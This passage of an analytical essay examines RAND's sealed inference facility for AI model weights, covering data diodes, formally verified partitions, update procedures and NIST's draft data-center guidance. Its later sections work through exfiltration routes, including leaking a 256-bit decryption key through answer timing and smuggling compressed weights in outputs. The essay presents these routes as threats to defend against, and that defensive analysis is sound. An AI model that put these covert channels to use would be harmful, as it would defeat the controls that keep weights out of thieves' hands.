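Comer and Young (2026) presented a closely related design exercise about four months earlier, in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. Their slides don't name the RAND report, but Comer works at RAND and the constraints match. They used a method from accident research that starts from the losses engineers want to prevent instead of a list of possible attacks. They set out the steps for running the facility, cut every step and feature it could do without, and worked out how each remaining part must behave. They compare the result to a factory and see "limited upside" in adding controls to a general-purpose data center.

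According to Guo and Tomlinson, servers have a small separate processor that lets administrators restart the machine, change its startup settings and update its firmware remotely, independently of the operating system. Designers usually protect this processor with passwords and monitoring. A designer who starts from losses can instead ask whether the facility needs remote administration at all. Leaving it out gives attackers one less thing to break into, but someone then has to go in when a server gets stuck.

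### Partitions, diodes and verified protocols

RAND's architecture divides the system into strict partitions, so that an intruder in one doesn't control the others. Data diodes allow data to pass in only one direction. Formally verified protocols govern what may cross from one partition to another.

The simplest data diode is an optical fiber with a light source at one end and a detector at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so it can't reply, whatever software an attacker installs there. A firewall can also block replies, but an attacker may find a flaw in its software or change its settings. Nuclear power plants use diodes to send readings from control systems to office computers without letting those computers send commands back.

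One-way links are awkward because most network software relies on replies to find out whether a message arrived. Over a diode, the sender can repeat each message instead. If one message in 1,000 went missing at random, the chance of losing all three copies of a message would be

0.001³ = 10⁻⁹,

or one in a billion.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program always meets a precise specification. Testing can't establish this, because there are too many possible inputs. A 1,000-byte message alone has

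256¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10²⁴⁰⁸

possible values, and a proof covers all of them. But proofs are easiest for small programs. The best-known example, the seL4 operating system kernel, had about 8,700 lines of code, and the original proof took about 20 person-years. RAND's insistence on minimal, purpose-built features is therefore partly what makes verification realistic.

A facility with four partitions shows how one request could travel (the number is only for illustration):

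1. An intake partition identifies the user and puts the question into a fixed format, such as plain text of limited length.
2. A diode carries the question to a checking partition, where a verified program discards anything in the wrong format.
3. The model partition, which holds the decrypted weights, writes an answer.
4. A release partition checks the answer's length and format, and sends it out through another diode.

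The two diodes point in opposite directions, so together they still form a loop. An attacker who controlled every partition along it could send instructions in and get stolen data out. But he would have to break into most of them without knowing whether his attacks had worked, because those partitions can't send anything outside. Over an ordinary connection, he could read the error message from a failed attempt and adjust.

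### What the constraints restore

RAND accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and each restores something that nuclear rules take for granted.

Keeping the facility's software fixed helps proofs about that software and military-style certifications remain valid. Both hold as long as the software and the hardware it depends on stay the same.

Restricted access brings back rare handling by a few people. Hardware failures might seem to rule this out, but the facility can be small. The Meta training run with 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days used 16,384 accelerators, which gives a yearly rate of

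419 ÷ (16,384 × 54) × 365 ≈ 0.17 per accelerator.

At that rate, a site with 100 accelerators would have about 17 interruptions a year, or one every three weeks. This is only a rough estimate, because serving strains hardware differently from training. Software could restart some of the machines, and the rest could stay switched off until a two-person team made its monthly visit, following a written procedure. The two-person rule is much easier to follow for 12 visits a year than for hundreds of access requests a day.

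Because the facility has limited connectivity and a fixed set of machines, its owner can also list every place where copies of the weights should be. A facility with ten servers, each running one replica, would have ten running copies and an encrypted one in storage. A public service that starts replicas on demand has no fixed list. The list can't prove that nobody made another copy, but there are few places in the facility from which someone could have made one.

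Comer and Young also chose a service that tolerates delays and runs intermittently, which lets staff shut the facility down whenever a seal looks wrong. A company with paying customers would need much better evidence before shutting down.

### Where it could be used

RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments, and accepts that the constraints limit their general use. National security is a natural fit because analysts who handle secrets already work in closed rooms, as the scientists using o3 at Los Alamos do. Emergency response is a less obvious fit because a disaster planner can wait a minute for an answer but not until tomorrow, so an intermittent service would need enough backup sites to cover its closures. The planner would also have to include current maps and reports in the request, because the model couldn't look them up.

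RAND's claim that developers can build these facilities today with "proven technologies" is plausible for the separate parts, since diodes, guarded rooms and small verified programs all exist. But RAND also recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the combination has not yet been proven.

The accelerators are the most doubtful component, since a buyer can't verify them and the better-isolated chips in the SL5 draft may not arrive in time. A compromised accelerator in an ordinary data center might reach the internet through its host computer, but in RAND's sealed facility it could send data out only through the release partition, so the facility depends less on its chips. This is a good reason to think it could be ready before an SL5 site for training.

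### Answers still leave

No protocol can guarantee that an answer contains no information about the weights, since the model uses the weights to produce it. A verified release program can guarantee how much data leaves and in what form. Suppose the facility sends out 10,000 answers a day, each of 500 tokens at two bytes per token. Even if a thief replaced every answer with a piece of a one-terabyte model, he would need

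10¹² ÷ (10,000 × 1,000) = 100,000 days ≈ 274 years.

With 100-fold compression, the time falls to about 2.7 years, but users would notice long before then that they were receiving nonsense. A small, specialized service can therefore have a tighter limit than a popular chatbot can.

The key that decrypts the stored weights is another matter. It is only 32 bytes long, so it fits easily inside one answer. A thief who had copied the encrypted file while it was on its way to the facility would need nothing else. He might not even have to alter the text. If a compromised program could send each answer at any one of 1,000 distinguishable moments, its timing would carry

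log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits,

so 26 answers would be enough to reveal a 256-bit key.

One partition could hold the key, decrypt the weights and pass them through a diode to the model partition, which would never hold the key. Releasing answers at fixed times, such as once a minute, would remove most of the timing signal. Some users could tolerate the delay, but people using an ordinary chatbot would probably complain.

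### The weights come from somewhere else

A facility that only runs finished models has to get them from a facility that trains them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes data centers for frontier training as an unprecedented concentration of value, because they hold algorithms and training data as well as weights. Training centers are harder to seal. In 2025 Thiergart said developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although she expected this to become less common.

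The nuclear laboratories have a similar problem. Classified nuclear weapons systems run on closed networks, but AI training pipelines and data staging areas often run in less restricted spaces, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. A spy who can copy a model there has no reason to attack the sealed facility. To keep the weights secret, a developer would have to train the model under comparable protection, perhaps in the SL5 draft's Weight Enclaves, and never run it anywhere less secure.

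The facility would still have some value if the same model also served the public, because RAND's design is meant to protect the model's integrity as well as its secrecy. Stealing any copy reveals the weights, but tampering with a copy in a public data center doesn't change the one in the sealed facility. An intelligence agency that relies on the model's answers therefore has reason to guard its own copy, even when a thief could find the same weights elsewhere. In this respect, each copy is like a separate warhead. However, if someone sabotaged the model during training, it would arrive at the facility already sabotaged, with a hash that matches the developer's records.

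### Every update reopens the facility

In an ordinary cloud service, switching models can be as simple as editing a setting. At an isolated site, according to the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026), each update needs a signed release, another security review and a custody log. The weights then travel on encrypted media or through a one-way diode.

A diode would let staff update the model without opening the vault. It could also be fast, because a limit meant to stop theft applies only to outbound data. But a fast inbound link also makes it easier to send in malicious software, so the facility would have to check the developer's signature before loading anything. Someone who obtained the signing key could still get malicious software through.

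The work an update requires depends on what changes. New weights for a model with the same structure could run on the same software, so the existing proofs would still hold, although someone would have to test the model's behavior again. A new structure might need new serving code or more memory, which would require further certification work and perhaps reopening the sealed building.

Security fixes are the most difficult case. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first known use by attackers has fallen sharply since 2018. A site that takes a month to approve a patch could be vulnerable for most of that month. Removing features helps, since a flaw in remote administration software is harmless at a site that doesn't have that software. A flaw in the checking or release program would still need urgent attention. The operators could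 shut the facility down until they had fixed it, which is another advantage of an intermittent service.

### NIST's ordinary AI data center

RAND's facility would be unusual among AI data centers. NIST's draft SP 800-239 (Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026) describes AI data centers in general, with four zones for computing, storage, access and management. An AI gateway in the access zone receives requests from outside and sends them to the right servers.

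| | Sealed inference facility | AI data center in NIST's draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Work** | Runs finished models | Prepares data, trains models and runs them |
| **Users** | A few approved organizations | Many customers, who may share an accelerator |
| **Outside information** | Only what the request includes | Company documents, live databases and other systems |
| **Software** | Fixed | Varied, with frequent model updates |
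| **Administration** | Rare visits to the site | Remote access to servers |

Sharing hardware between customers creates risks that a single-purpose facility can largely avoid. For example, if an operator doesn't properly clear an accelerator's memory between jobs, the next customer may be able to read data left by the previous one.

The sealed facility would be especially restrictive for AI agents. An agent that searches files, runs programs and reads the results may need hundreds of exchanges with other systems. If the facility released answers once a minute, a task with 200 exchanges would take at least 200 minutes, even if every other step were instant. NIST's draft, by contrast, assumes that agents will exchange data with outside systems and classifies the agents as possible insiders.

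The draft allows for stricter sites, with rate-limited gateways for some high-security data centers and, in some cases, physical isolation from other networks. It also recommends that a person give final approval before a model goes into production, which is reasonable even for a busy service because models go into production far less often than replicas are loaded. But the draft covers only the computing environment, leaving buildings, staff and supply chains to separate work. It is also voluntary, though the law firm Wiley expects in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that NIST's final guidance may appear in government contracts.

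A developer could put the same terabyte of weights in a sealed data center or an ordinary one. In the sealed one, only a few people would handle the weights, and only rarely, under procedures that stayed the same for months. Nuclear custody would be a good model for their work. In the ordinary one, most of those procedures would fail within a day. Since the file is identical, how well nuclear rules can prevent a theft must depend mostly on how people use the weights. But nuclear rules would fail after a theft from either building because of the nature of weights, since the developer could not get a readable copy back once it got out.
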